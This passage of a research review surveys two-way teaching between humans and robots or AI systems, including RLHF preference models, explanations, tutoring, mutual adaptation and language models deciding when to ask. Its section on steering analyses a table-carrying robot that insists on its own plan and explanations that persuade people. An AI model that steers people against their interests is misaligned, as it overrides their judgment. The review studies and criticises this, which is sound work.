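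Richter and colleagues conclude that their feedback improved people's understanding of the robot, because the group that received it taught the robot more concepts as the session went on. But this group rated their own understanding slightly lower than the others rated theirs. Lee found that the people who felt most confident about a robot's behaviour were the worst at predicting it, so self-ratings are a poor guide to understanding. Teaching scores don't measure understanding either. Richter and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that fits both results: people no longer got positive feedback for teaching something by accident, so they were less likely to continue with a method that didn't work.

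People also found the score hard to understand. One reason may be that the supervisor based its feedback on the average of all turns so far. Someone who scores 1, 1 and then 0 has an average of 0.67, so their first successful lesson still looks mostly like a failure.

A more basic limitation outside the laboratory is that the method needs a list of everything the robot could learn and a statement of what the person means by each lesson. If a language model can work out from ten words that the person wants unique colours, the robot could use those words directly. Richter and colleagues kept the text from the robot because they wanted to study the feedback. The approach makes most sense for lessons that are hard to put into words, but people would also struggle to type an intention for those lessons.

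### Displaying what the robot has learned

A system can show the person what the robot has inferred instead of scoring the lesson. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a headset that displays, in the space around a robot arm, the movements the arm has learned. The colour and transparency of each path change as the robot updates its estimate of the person's goal. A wristband also prompts the person towards useful input, since someone who can see that the robot is unsure may still not know which demonstration would help.

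If a display of this kind showed where the robot would put the fork after the plate had moved, it would reveal the error but not why the robot had learned the wrong rule. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that people also need to know how the machine works, and that robots designed to seem human make this harder. Parents often teach children by repeating an action with small changes. A teacher who treats the robot like a child will therefore give it clusters of near-identical examples, but some learning algorithms need examples in random order.

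Their own robot seems to recognize objects and understand speech, but it identifies each object by a printed marker, similar to a QR code, and accepts only commands that fit a fixed grammar. Someone who holds a cup with the marker facing away from the robot may conclude that it has forgotten what a cup is, and teach it the word again.

Hindemith and colleagues made a video that explained these mechanisms without phrases such as "the robot hears the user", which suggest human abilities. They also made a display that showed the robot's internal states during the interaction. Participants in an online study saw the video, the display, both or neither, then watched interactions that went wrong and tried to explain why. The researchers report that communicating technical concepts can improve people's mental models. Participants only diagnosed failures in other people's interactions, so the study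 doesn't show whether they would have taught the robot better themselves.

### Training people to match the algorithm's assumptions

A more direct remedy is to change how people teach. Guidance from Sun and colleagues helped beginners choose better demonstrations. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare two examples of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The algorithm has to assume what people are comparing.

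Suppose a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is ten moves away. In one clip, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it drives three moves towards the destination and collects no coins, for a total of −3. The most common model assumes that people compare these totals, which favour the first clip. An alternative assumes that they compare regret, measured here as the points lost relative to the best possible driving, which favours the second. The second clip has a regret of 0. The first has a regret of 4, because the car ends 13 moves from its destination instead of 7, and the coins make up only 2 of those 6 points.

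With noisily rational choice and β = 1, someone who compares totals picks the second clip 12% of the time, and someone with the same reward function who compares regret picks it 98% of the time. If the algorithm assumes that people compare totals, it may infer that the person who compares regret dislikes coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to a chosen model. They showed people the total reward or the regret for each clip, taught them to calculate one or the other, or changed only the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Everyone learned the car's reward function first, so the researchers could check what the algorithm inferred against it.

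| Method | People per group | Closer to totals? | Closer to regret? | Better inferred reward functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Both models |
| Train people | 10 | Yes | Yes | Regret only |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No | Both models |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly | Both models |

The first method is only a proof of concept, since a designer who could display those numbers would already know the reward function. Training is practical but tiring. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game was too much for people. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed for a third model significantly shifted people's choices towards the regret model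 instead.

The samples are also effectively smaller than they appear in the significance tests, because the tests compare individual choices, and 500 choices by ten people are not 500 independent observations. The researchers judged the improvements in the last column by comparing graphs, without a formal test.

### What people lose by adapting

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. But changing how people express them can still remove information. In their example, comparing totals shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while comparing regret shows that buying a ticket is a bad decision. An algorithm that gets only one kind of answer can't learn both lessons. The researchers suggest deliberately collecting both kinds, so that the algorithm can interpret each answer according to the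 question it addresses.

The answers people give without training may also contain something they want the system to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Training these people to compare totals could make their answers more consistent but remove what they were trying to teach.

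This loss occurred in the cake game, where people wanted to point to the next object, found that it had no effect and stopped. Their teaching then fit the algorithm better but gave it less information. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate way to give guidance and changed the algorithm to use it, the average number of attempts needed to teach the task fell from 28.5 to 14.6. Training people to use rewards correctly would have taught them to leave out the messages that made this improvement possible.

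Adapting the person makes more sense when their habits give the robot no information, such as repeating a demonstration because they can't tell whether the first one worked. It is harder to justify when people's natural behaviour already fits a usable model. In the new game, untrained people matched the regret model better than trained people matched the totals model. Given those results, a designer could skip the training and switch the algorithm to the regret model, though this would require a more difficult calculation.

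## Robots that learn and teach in the same interaction

People can correct a robot that shows what it has inferred, and they can choose better lessons if it tells them how it learns. Some systems do both during a single task, so each side's next message depends on the last one it received. This exchange can clear up misunderstandings quickly, but it can also make them worse, as with the two cars that kept slowing down for each other.

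### Scouts that ask and explain

Yuan and colleagues built a computer game in which a person commands three robot scouts that must find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. The person sees how much each goal matters on this mission, expressed as weights that add up to 100%. The scouts don't know the weights and start by giving each goal 25%. The person can't move the scouts and sees only the parts of the map that the scouts have uncovered, so neither side can complete the mission properly alone.

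Each round has four steps:

1. Each scout proposes a route and, in some versions of the game, explains it.
2. The person accepts or rejects each of the three routes, which makes eight possible answers.
3. The scouts update their shared estimate of the weights.
4. A scout follows its route if the person accepted it. Otherwise it chooses a new one, using the updated weights, without asking again.

Yuan and colleagues' scouts propose the routes that currently seem best. The scouts would learn most from the person's answers about the routes they were least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues worried that proposing those would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they believed. If all three proposed routes ignore the suspicious devices on a mission where devices matter, the person can see what the scouts have got wrong. The scouts therefore use the same proposal to ask the person a question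 and to show their current belief.

### Why this answer and not another

The scouts interpret each answer in two ways. The first is literal, and compares plans that include a proposed route with plans that leave it out:

P(accept) = exp(β₁ × value with the route) / [exp(β₁ × value with the route) + exp(β₁ × value without it)]

This is noisily rational choice between two options. If the person accepts a detour to some gold, the scouts raise the weight on gold.

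The second interpretation is pragmatic. It assumes that the person knows how a literal scout would update its estimate, and prefers the answer that would bring the estimate closest to the truth:

P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × (distance between the updated weights and the true weights)²)

Suppose there are only two goals and two scouts, and the estimate is a single number, the weight on saving time, which starts at 50%. One scout proposes a shortcut and the other a detour to collect gold. The person accepts the shortcut and rejects the detour. With invented but plausible numbers, the four possible answers might compare as follows:

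| Answer | Weight on time after a literal update | Chance of this answer if the true weight is 70% (β₂ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the shortcut | 70% | 51% |
| Accept both | 55% | 32% |
| Reject both | 45% | 15% |
| Accept only the detour | 30% | 2% |

A literal scout would stop at 70%. A pragmatic scout doesn't know the true weight, so it uses 70% and calculates how far a person with that weight would move the estimate on average, which is about 11 percentage points. The actual answer moved it by 20, so the scout raises its estimate further, in proportion to the 9-point difference. If it adds the whole difference, its estimate rises to 79%. The person could have accepted both routes but didn't, which suggests that they care about time more than the literal reading implies.

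The method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Unlike cooperative inference, it doesn't need a table with a column for every target, which would be impossible to build when the target is a long list of numbers that can each take any value, as in a neural network. The learner reports its current predictions for a random batch of 20 examples, and the teacher picks one. The learner adjusts its numbers to fit that example, then adjusts them again by comparing it with the ones the teacher passed over. In simulations, this learner learned much faster than one that had an equally helpful teacher but ignored how the teacher chose. It kept an advantage even when it saw only one of the 19 rejected examples.

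The researchers also tested the method with human teachers. Each participant saw a map of 25 squares, coloured to show which were good, bad or neutral, and the learner's current estimate of the map. At each step, ten squares had an arrow showing the right direction to move, and the participant picked the arrow that would help the learner most. Every participant taught both kinds of learner. The learner that took the teacher's choice of arrow into account did significantly better on all five maps, although it learned less from people than from simulated teachers. The advantage disappeared when a program picked arrows at random, because the learner treated the random choices as informative.

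This result is better for pragmatic learners than Milli and Dragan's with the coloured tiles, where pragmatic interpretation didn't help even when people were teaching. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The people choosing arrows only had to teach, and the learner knew exactly which ten options they had. People walking across the coloured tiles were also trying to reach a goal, and a robot had to guess which of many possible routes they had considered.

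### How explanations changed what the scouts learned

All the scouts used the two-part method, so the scout game does not test whether the pragmatic part helped. Yuan and colleagues instead varied the explanations participants received. One group saw only the proposed routes. A second also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, for example that it was among the fastest 1% of those considered. A third got both the brief explanation and a fuller one, which covered what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights had changed. The scouts chose the form of their explanations based partly on people's satisfaction ratings, and shortened explanations they had given before.

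Every two rounds, participants also estimated what weights the scouts were using. The scouts never saw these estimates. The researchers could therefore measure both how well the scouts understood the person and how well the person understood the scouts.

| | Routes only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
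| When the scouts' estimates settled | 25% of the way through | 25% | 25% |
| When people's estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% | 50% |
| Average length of the game | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The agreement score is *Kendall's τ*, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. If no goals tie, a score of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of all pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%, where guessing would get 50%. The scouts learned fast, since a quarter of the game is only about four rounds, or twelve acceptances and rejections. But their rankings were still rough at that point, especially in the group without explanations.

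The scouts learned the same way in every group, so the differences in what the scouts learned must come from people's answers. People who knew why a scout had proposed a route gave answers that were more informative about their own weights. This is direct evidence that what a robot tells its teacher affects what the robot learns.

The full explanation gave people a significantly more accurate idea of the scouts' weights than the brief one did, but it did not improve the scouts' learning significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or may not have needed it because there were only eight possible answers. They conclude that explanations that help people interact with robots may not improve people's perception of how well the robots understand them. They measured that perception through people's estimates of the scouts' weights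 and did not ask whether people felt understood. They did ask about trust, which did not differ between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination in the end, so people had little reason to distrust them.

The analysis covers 135 students, 45 in each group. Of the 167 who passed the practice test, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers. Excluding outliers can make the differences between groups look clearer than they are. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether missions went better when the two sides understood each other, and they leave that for future work.

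### Telling people how to teach better

The scouts explain themselves, but a robot can also give people feedback on their teaching. MIND MELD learns how each person tends to correct a simulated car, then adjusts those corrections without telling the person. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) uses the same kind of information to tell people how to improve their corrections.

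A robot that gives such advice has to keep its model of the person up to date. Suppose a driver turns the wheel by 30 degrees when 20 would be right, and the robot has learned to subtract 10. If the driver takes the advice and starts turning by 20 degrees, but the robot still subtracts 10, it will now learn the wrong angle, 10 degrees. The original system could measure someone's style only on tasks whose right answers it already had. The new one adds a network that estimates the style while the person teaches, without needing those answers.

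In experiments with a driving simulator, the advice significantly improved people's demonstrations in two respects (p < 0.001), probably the size and timing of their corrections, the two habits the original system measured. The car also learned new tasks better (p = 0.045), though this result is only just significant. Another advantage of advice over silent adjustment is that people can disagree with it. A driver who takes bends wide to avoid getting carsick would at least find out that the robot treats this as a mistake.

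A robot can also give people information about its limits. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), people demonstrate movements that may be beyond the robot's reach or too fast for it to copy. People need feedback about this because a movement that is easy for a human arm may look like a good demonstration even when the robot can't copy it. The system can display how feasible a movement was after the person finishes it, signal feasibility through touch during the movement, or do both. The feedback kept more of people's movements within the robot's reach when they inserted a peg, and within its speed limit when they traced a circle. People found the combination of display and touch less work than touch alone.

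A third kind of message is about the robot's mistakes. The doctoral thesis *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (2024) presents a method called LIFI, in which a person steps in when the robot is going wrong. The robot then names a feature of the situation as its explanation for the failure, and changes its behaviour. If it names the wrong feature, the person can find out before the robot repeats the mistake elsewhere.

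### Swapping jobs

Teammates sometimes train in each other's jobs so that each knows what the other needs. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) applied this practice to a task in which a person and a robot work together, one placing screws and the other drilling them. While the person places screws, the robot learns the order in which the person likes to work. They then swap jobs, and the robot learns how to drill from the person, who drills as they would like the robot to. Meanwhile, the person learns what the robot will do by watching it place the screws.

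The comparison group in the 36-person study trained the robot through reinforcement learning, by rewarding or punishing its actions. When participants later worked with a real robot, those who had cross-trained spent 71% more time working simultaneously with it and 41% less time waiting than the comparison group. They also trusted the robot more.

However, the two kinds of training differed in more than the job swap. The cross-trained robot learned from people's actions, and the other robot learned from their rewards. People often use rewards to send messages that the algorithm misinterprets, as they did when teaching the cake-baking robot. Some of the benefit may therefore come from replacing rewards with demonstrations. Measuring the effect of the swap alone would have required a third group of people who demonstrated the robot's job without watching the robot do theirs.

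### Letting the robot try first

A teacher can show a robot a movement by holding and guiding its arms. The robot usually stays passive, so the teacher doesn't learn what it would have done. Fukushima and Tani (2026), in *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots*, compared this method with one in which the robot attempts the movement and the teacher pushes its arms only where necessary. The teacher sees from the attempt what the robot has learned and shows it what to change by pushing.

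A humanoid robot had to pick up a cylinder from anywhere in a circular area 36 cm across and put it back in the centre. It had ten lessons, each with the cylinder in a different place, and trained its neural network after every one. The first lesson was the same in both conditions because the robot had not yet learned anything it could attempt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three sets of positions. After the last lesson in each set, they tested the robot ten times without a tutor. They then replaced the human tutor with an artificial one.

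| Tutor | Error allowed | Success after passive lessons | Success after attempting the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 6.5 cm | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Human | About 4.4 cm | 10.0% | 76.7% |
| Artificial | About 6.5 cm | 26.7% | 83.3% |
| Artificial | About 4.4 cm | 13.3% | 66.7% |

Fukushima and Tani attribute the difference to the consistency of the lessons. A tutor guiding a passive robot to pick up a cylinder may use a different path and speed each time, and a network trained on all of them may learn an average that doesn't work. In one test, the passively taught robot stopped partway through and held the same posture until time ran out. When the robot makes the first attempt, the tutor changes only what needs changing, so each new lesson stays close to what the robot already does. The human tutor also had to push less as the lessons went on.

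The only human tutor was one of the experimenters, who may have taught differently in the condition they expected to work. The artificial tutor avoids this bias, but the researchers trained it to vary its movements as a person would, which made its lessons to a passive robot inconsistent. A tutor who guided the passive robot the same way every time might have narrowed the gap.

The artificial tutor blends its movement with the robot's, as in shared control, and a weight w sets the tutor's share. It depends on d, the difference between the two movements divided by the variation that the tutor considers normal at that point. When d is below a threshold of 1, w is 0, and above it, w = 1 − exp(−10d). The researchers wanted the tutor to intervene more strongly as the difference grew, but with these published settings w jumps from 0 to more than 0.9999 at the threshold. So the tutor either leaves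 that part of the movement to the robot or takes it over almost completely. A human tutor can give a light push, which may be one reason the human's lessons worked better.

### Learning by teaching a robot

In all these systems, the person teaches so that the robot will learn. A person can also teach a robot in order to learn, since children often learn a subject better when they have to teach it. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of French lessons with 58 children aged eight and nine at a British primary school. One game covered the names of body parts, and the other covered the French words for "a" and "the", which show whether a noun is masculine, feminine or plural.

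The robot chose one of three answers to each question, at first randomly, and the child marked it right or wrong. The robot updated its estimate of how good that answer was, counting right as +1 and wrong as −1. It used the cake-baking robot's formula without the term for future rewards, so it couldn't learn to repeat a mistake in order to collect praise later. In the comparison condition, children took the same quiz alone on a tablet. Each child taught the robot in one game and practised alone in the other.

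Two weeks later, the children who had taught the robot the parts of the body scored 0.9 points higher on average than before the game, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower, a significant difference. The difference for grammar was not significant, although Tarakli and colleagues emphasize grammar in their summary and conclusion. Neither difference was significant immediately after the games.

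The advantage may not come from teaching itself. Children spent more than twice as long on each question with the robot. It pointed to the part of the body the question was about, and when a child marked an answer wrong, the two went over the correct one together. Children who practised alone with the same gestures, review and extra time might have remembered just as much.

This kind of teaching also depends on how much the teacher already knows. The children marked 89% of the robot's answers correctly in the vocabulary game but 74% in the grammar game. A child who approves a wrong answer trains the robot to give it again, which may strengthen the child's own mistake. The school reduced this risk by teaching the material in class two days earlier, and the children could look up the answers in a help panel.

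### Guiding or giving way

A person and a robot may each have a plan that would work if the other followed it. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov et al., 2016) studies this with a pair carrying a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door or so that the person does. The first plan is better because the robot's sensors then point towards the door, but the person may start turning the table the other way. The robot can then keep to its own plan or adopt the person's.

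The best choice depends on the person's *adaptability*, the probability that they will switch to the robot's plan after seeing it insist. The robot doesn't know this probability, so it estimates it and updates the estimate after each attempt. If the person seems adaptable, the robot guides them towards the better plan; otherwise it follows theirs to keep their trust.

Suppose half of all people are adaptable and switch 80% of the time, while the other half are stubborn and switch 10% of the time. Each time the robot insists, the pair loses 2 points for the delay, and the robot's plan is worth 8 points more than the person's.

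| Refusals so far | Belief that the person is adaptable | Chance that they switch next time | Expected gain from insisting once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 0.45 × 8 − 2 = 1.6 |
| 1 | 18% | 23% | 0.23 × 8 − 2 = −0.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 0.13 × 8 − 2 = −0.9 |

The robot should therefore insist once and give way if the person refuses. If its plan were worth 20 points more, it would insist even after two refusals.

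The researchers compared their robot with one that always insisted on the better plan and one that had learned the person's plan through cross-training. Mutual adaptation significantly improved team performance, and people rated the robot's performance and trustworthiness about as highly as after cross-training. A cross-trained robot learns what the person prefers, so it can't lead them to a plan they haven't thought of.

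The seven systems differ in what passes in each direction and in what the robot's side is supposed to change about the person:

| System | From person to robot | From robot to person | Comparison | Intended change in the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout game | Accepted and rejected routes | Proposed routes and reasons | Routes without reasons | Understands what the scouts have inferred |
| Iterative teacher-aware learning | The most helpful arrow | Its current idea of the map | A learner that ignores how the person chose | Knows what the learner still gets wrong |
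| Reciprocal MIND MELD | Steering corrections | Advice about those corrections | Teaching without the advice | Gives better corrections |
| Cross-training | Actions in both jobs | Actions in both jobs | A robot that learns from rewards | Can predict the robot |
| Bidirectional tutoring | Pushes on the robot's arms | Attempts at the movement | A passive robot | Intervenes only where needed |
| French lessons | Marks for each answer | Answers, including wrong ones | The same quiz alone | Remembers more French |
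| Mutual adaptation | Switching or refusing | Insisting or giving way | A robot that always insists, and cross-training | Adopts the better plan |

### Where teaching becomes steering

Most of these robots try to change what people know or how well they can do something. The table-carrying robot tries to change what people do, and it can succeed even if they never learn why its plan is better. If teaching means giving people reasons or skills they can use for themselves, this robot is closer to steering people than teaching them.

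There is a good case for a robot insisting on the better plan. A robot that always gives way leaves the pair with the worse plan, and the person may never discover the better one. Many people will have turned the table one way without thinking, and lose nothing by turning it the other way. Insisting by pulling on the table takes a few seconds, less than a discussion would, and the person can refuse. A robot that estimates the person's adaptability also pushes less hard than one that insists every time.

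The objection is that the 8 points are the robot's own estimate. If the two face each other across the table and the robot faces the door, the person has to walk out backwards. Someone with a bad knee may dislike this but give way to be polite. In the example, a single switch raises the robot's belief that this person is adaptable from 50% to 89%, even though it doesn't show whether the person was happy to switch. The robot will then be more likely to insist next time, so the most accommodating people get their own way least often.

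This happens because the robot treats its reward function as known and people's behaviour as evidence only of how adaptable they are. In an assistance game, a refusal would also be evidence that the robot was wrong about what the person wants. But a stubborn person and one with a good reason may refuse in the same way. The robot can't tell them apart by pulling on the table again, so it has to ask, or explain its plan and listen to the objection.

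A robot can also influence people more mildly, by reminding them to give it feedback. Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 71 people play Space Invaders with a robot that did this. Their results suggest that reminders can change how much feedback people give and how they feel about the robot. The robot is mainly inviting correction, since its reminders push people to say more but not to give a particular answer.

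Explanations make a robot's influence more open, but they can also steer people. In the scout game, the brief explanations mentioned only a route's main benefit, while the full ones included the costs. People who saw only the benefits gave answers that were about as useful, but had a less accurate idea of what the scouts valued. A persuasive explanation could also reinforce a robot's mistake. If the scouts overestimate how much time matters to the person and describe a route as very fast, the person may accept it for that reason, and the scouts will then count the acceptance as evidence that time matters.

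In the experiment, explanations improved the scouts' estimates overall, so any such effect was smaller than the benefit. But the participants could see the true weights on the screen and check every proposal against them. Someone who is still working out what they want has no such list and is easier for a robot to persuade.

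## Two-way teaching with AI systems that use language

In the cake game, people who wanted the robot to pick up the bowl could only click on it and send a reward, which the algorithm misread. With a system that understood language, they could have said "take the bowl". They could also have stated a rule ("flour goes in before eggs") or described what they cared about ("better slow than burnt"). The system could have asked which bowl they meant, repeated the request in its own words or explained why it chose a different bowl.

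Interpreting words still requires assumptions, as interpreting movements does. "Take the bowl" might apply only to the cake being made or to every cake from now on, and the listener has to work out which.

### Orders and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies how people choose between *instructions*, which name an action to take, and *descriptions*, which give information about the reward function. In its example, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. Green mushrooms are worth 2 points, red ones 0 and blue ones −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a solid colour adds nothing. Each patch contains three of the nine possible kinds, and the tourist picks one mushroom per patch. The guide knows the values but sees only the first patch, and can send one message.

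The value of a message to the guide is

U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

The *horizon*, H, is the number of patches the tourist will visit. The present reward is what the guide expects the tourist to get from the first patch, and the future reward is the average they expect from a patch the guide can't see. The guide is noisily rational, with U as the value of each message.

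Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (1 point), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). A literal tourist follows an instruction if the named mushroom is there, and otherwise picks at random. After a description, they favour mushrooms that seem better because of it. With the paper's settings, three true messages would have these values:

| Message | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
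|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who will pick only once. If the tourist will pick from four patches, the best message is about green mushrooms, even though the first patch has none.

Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants each advise 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. As the model predicts, people preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting more than one. But they were more honest than the model predicts. In the example with two patches, claiming that spots are worth 2 would score 0.81, higher than the truth would, because the tourist would follow the advice more reliably, but participants usually chose the true value.

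The researchers then tested how well different listeners could use the 2,772 messages. A pragmatic listener works out which reward functions would have led the guide to send that message. The table shows the average reward each listener would get from an unseen patch, where perfect knowledge would earn 1.75:

| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
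| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

The last listener infers the horizon and the reward function together, much as Losey and O'Malley's robot infers a target and a teaching strategy. It takes an instruction as a sign that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, so it generalizes from the instruction cautiously.

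Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, unlike in Milli and Dragan's test with the coloured tiles. The gain came from instructions, where inferring the horizon added 0.42 points per message, while with descriptions it lost 0.07. The literal listener was a weak baseline, though, because an instruction taught it nothing about any other mushroom. The menus also gave every message a fixed meaning that everyone knew, unlike ordinary speech.

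### Reading words together with actions

Suppose someone says "Can you pass me the red key?" in a room with three red keys. What they have just been doing may show which one they need. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines the two kinds of evidence:

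P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

CLIPS assumes that the person plans for both partners, carries out their own part and mentions a few of the steps. For each possible goal, a planner calculates how likely the person's movements would be, and a language model estimates how likely someone would be to describe the planned steps in the words the person used. If two goals each need a different red key, the person's words may fit both equally well. But if the person has taken a path that is four times as likely for the first goal, CLIPS gives that goal a probability of 80%.

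The assistant leaves its own behaviour out of the calculation. If it counted its standing still so far as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. The robot car that kept slowing down made a similar mistake by treating a reaction to its own behaviour as independent evidence.

CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the remaining possible goals, so it can help before the person's goal is certain. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to two of the gems the person might want.

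The main test used 30 puzzles with four gems, each a possible goal:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% |

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, did little better than guessing. It saw only the last frame of each puzzle, and its score is weak evidence about current models. Comparing CLIPS with the versions given only words or only actions is more useful, because they otherwise used the same method.

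CLIPS calculates a probability for every goal on its list, which is possible with four gems but not with everything a person might ask for. It also can't ask which key the person means, an ability that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave for future work.

### What users leave unsaid

Language models don't need a list of goals, so they can attempt almost any request. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested whether eight models could work out what a speaker meant when it differed from the literal words, as in irony or an indirect request. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Some questions used situations written for testing, and others came from existing dialogue, including television comedy.

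The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 97.5% of the written English items right and 86.4% of the dialogue items. Part of that drop comes from a different mix of questions, but on the three skills that both sets tested with the same kinds of question (humour, irony and hints), Gemini's average also fell, from 98.6% to 86.7%. Across all eight models, the overall average fell from 73.6% to 54.8%. The models also took conversational remarks literally more often than people did. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, so the models may score higher in normal use.

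Choosing the right meaning from a list is easier than noticing that a request leaves something out. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space". The user would expect the model to spare active projects and any files that have no backup, but doesn't say so. The models could discover such requirements by exploring a simulated phone or computer. GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios.

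That figure comes from scenarios that the researchers, who work for the data company Labelbox, kept only if at least one leading model failed and another passed. Missing one requirement also counted as failing the whole scenario. The figure therefore does not mean that the model mishandles half of ordinary requests.

A wrong guess about the target might put a screw in the wrong box in a robot study, but it can do more damage when a language model has access to a company's computers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of widely used coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, varying how clearly the request identified what to change. Unclear targets were the main cause of agents acting on the wrong thing. Hints about how much damage a mistake could do only weakly affected the agents' behaviour.

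### Deciding when to ask

An agent that can't tell which server the user means could ask, but asking has a downside. Bila and colleagues' block-building test showed that models may report lower confidence when the speaker is unreliable and still fail to direct their questions sensibly. Newer experiments directly vary how large the downside of asking is.

In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the model could give up points to use an expert's answer instead of its own. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.1 points, asking earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average, so the model should ask only if it is less than 70% sure of its own answer.

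At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert scored −0.5 or less even when the expert answered correctly, while a model that gave its own wrong answer scored 0. Asking was therefore always the worse choice, yet the seven models asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 asked more than half the time at that penalty.

The models could read and compare two numbers, but when they had to combine accuracy and cost themselves, they chose the better option in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. In a separate test, a simple external rule for deciding when to ask earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions. A designer could therefore let the model answer questions but use ordinary arithmetic to decide when it should ask.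 However, the experiment concerned factual questions, and a model's uncertainty about what a user wants is harder to quantify.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) found the same insensitivity to cost in models that had to help a robot recover from failures. Without help, four models did no better than always giving the most common answer, but asking one question raised their accuracy to between 70% and 81%. The stated cost of a question ranged from 1 to 10, and the best policy was to ask up to a cost of about 5.3 and act alone above that. Of the two main models, Qwen always asked, while Cosmos asked between 11% and 89% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt but not on the cost. The answers also helped much less when people did not use the robot's vocabulary, so a system may have to teach its user how to reply.

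Models also differ in how often they ask questions, when they ask them and how they word them. In the long office tasks studied in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the user a question in 52 of 100 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked its first at 50%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which of two definitions of the first quarter to use, while Claude tended to ask broader ones. A question halfway through a task may come too late if the agent has already written half a report using the wrong definition.

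### Language models as teachers

A good teacher works out what a learner is missing. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this, using a task they had previously given to people. A student moves down a map, collecting points at each stop, but knows only some of the connections between stops. The teacher sees the whole map and the student's route, and can reveal one connection.

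A lazy teacher would reveal the connection between the stops with the most points. The best teacher reasons backwards from the route, because a student who passed up a much better one probably didn't know about part of it. For each connection x, this teacher calculates:

value of x = sum over possible gaps in knowledge of [probability of the gaps given the route × points gained by learning x]

This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the teacher already knows the student's reward function and infers their knowledge.

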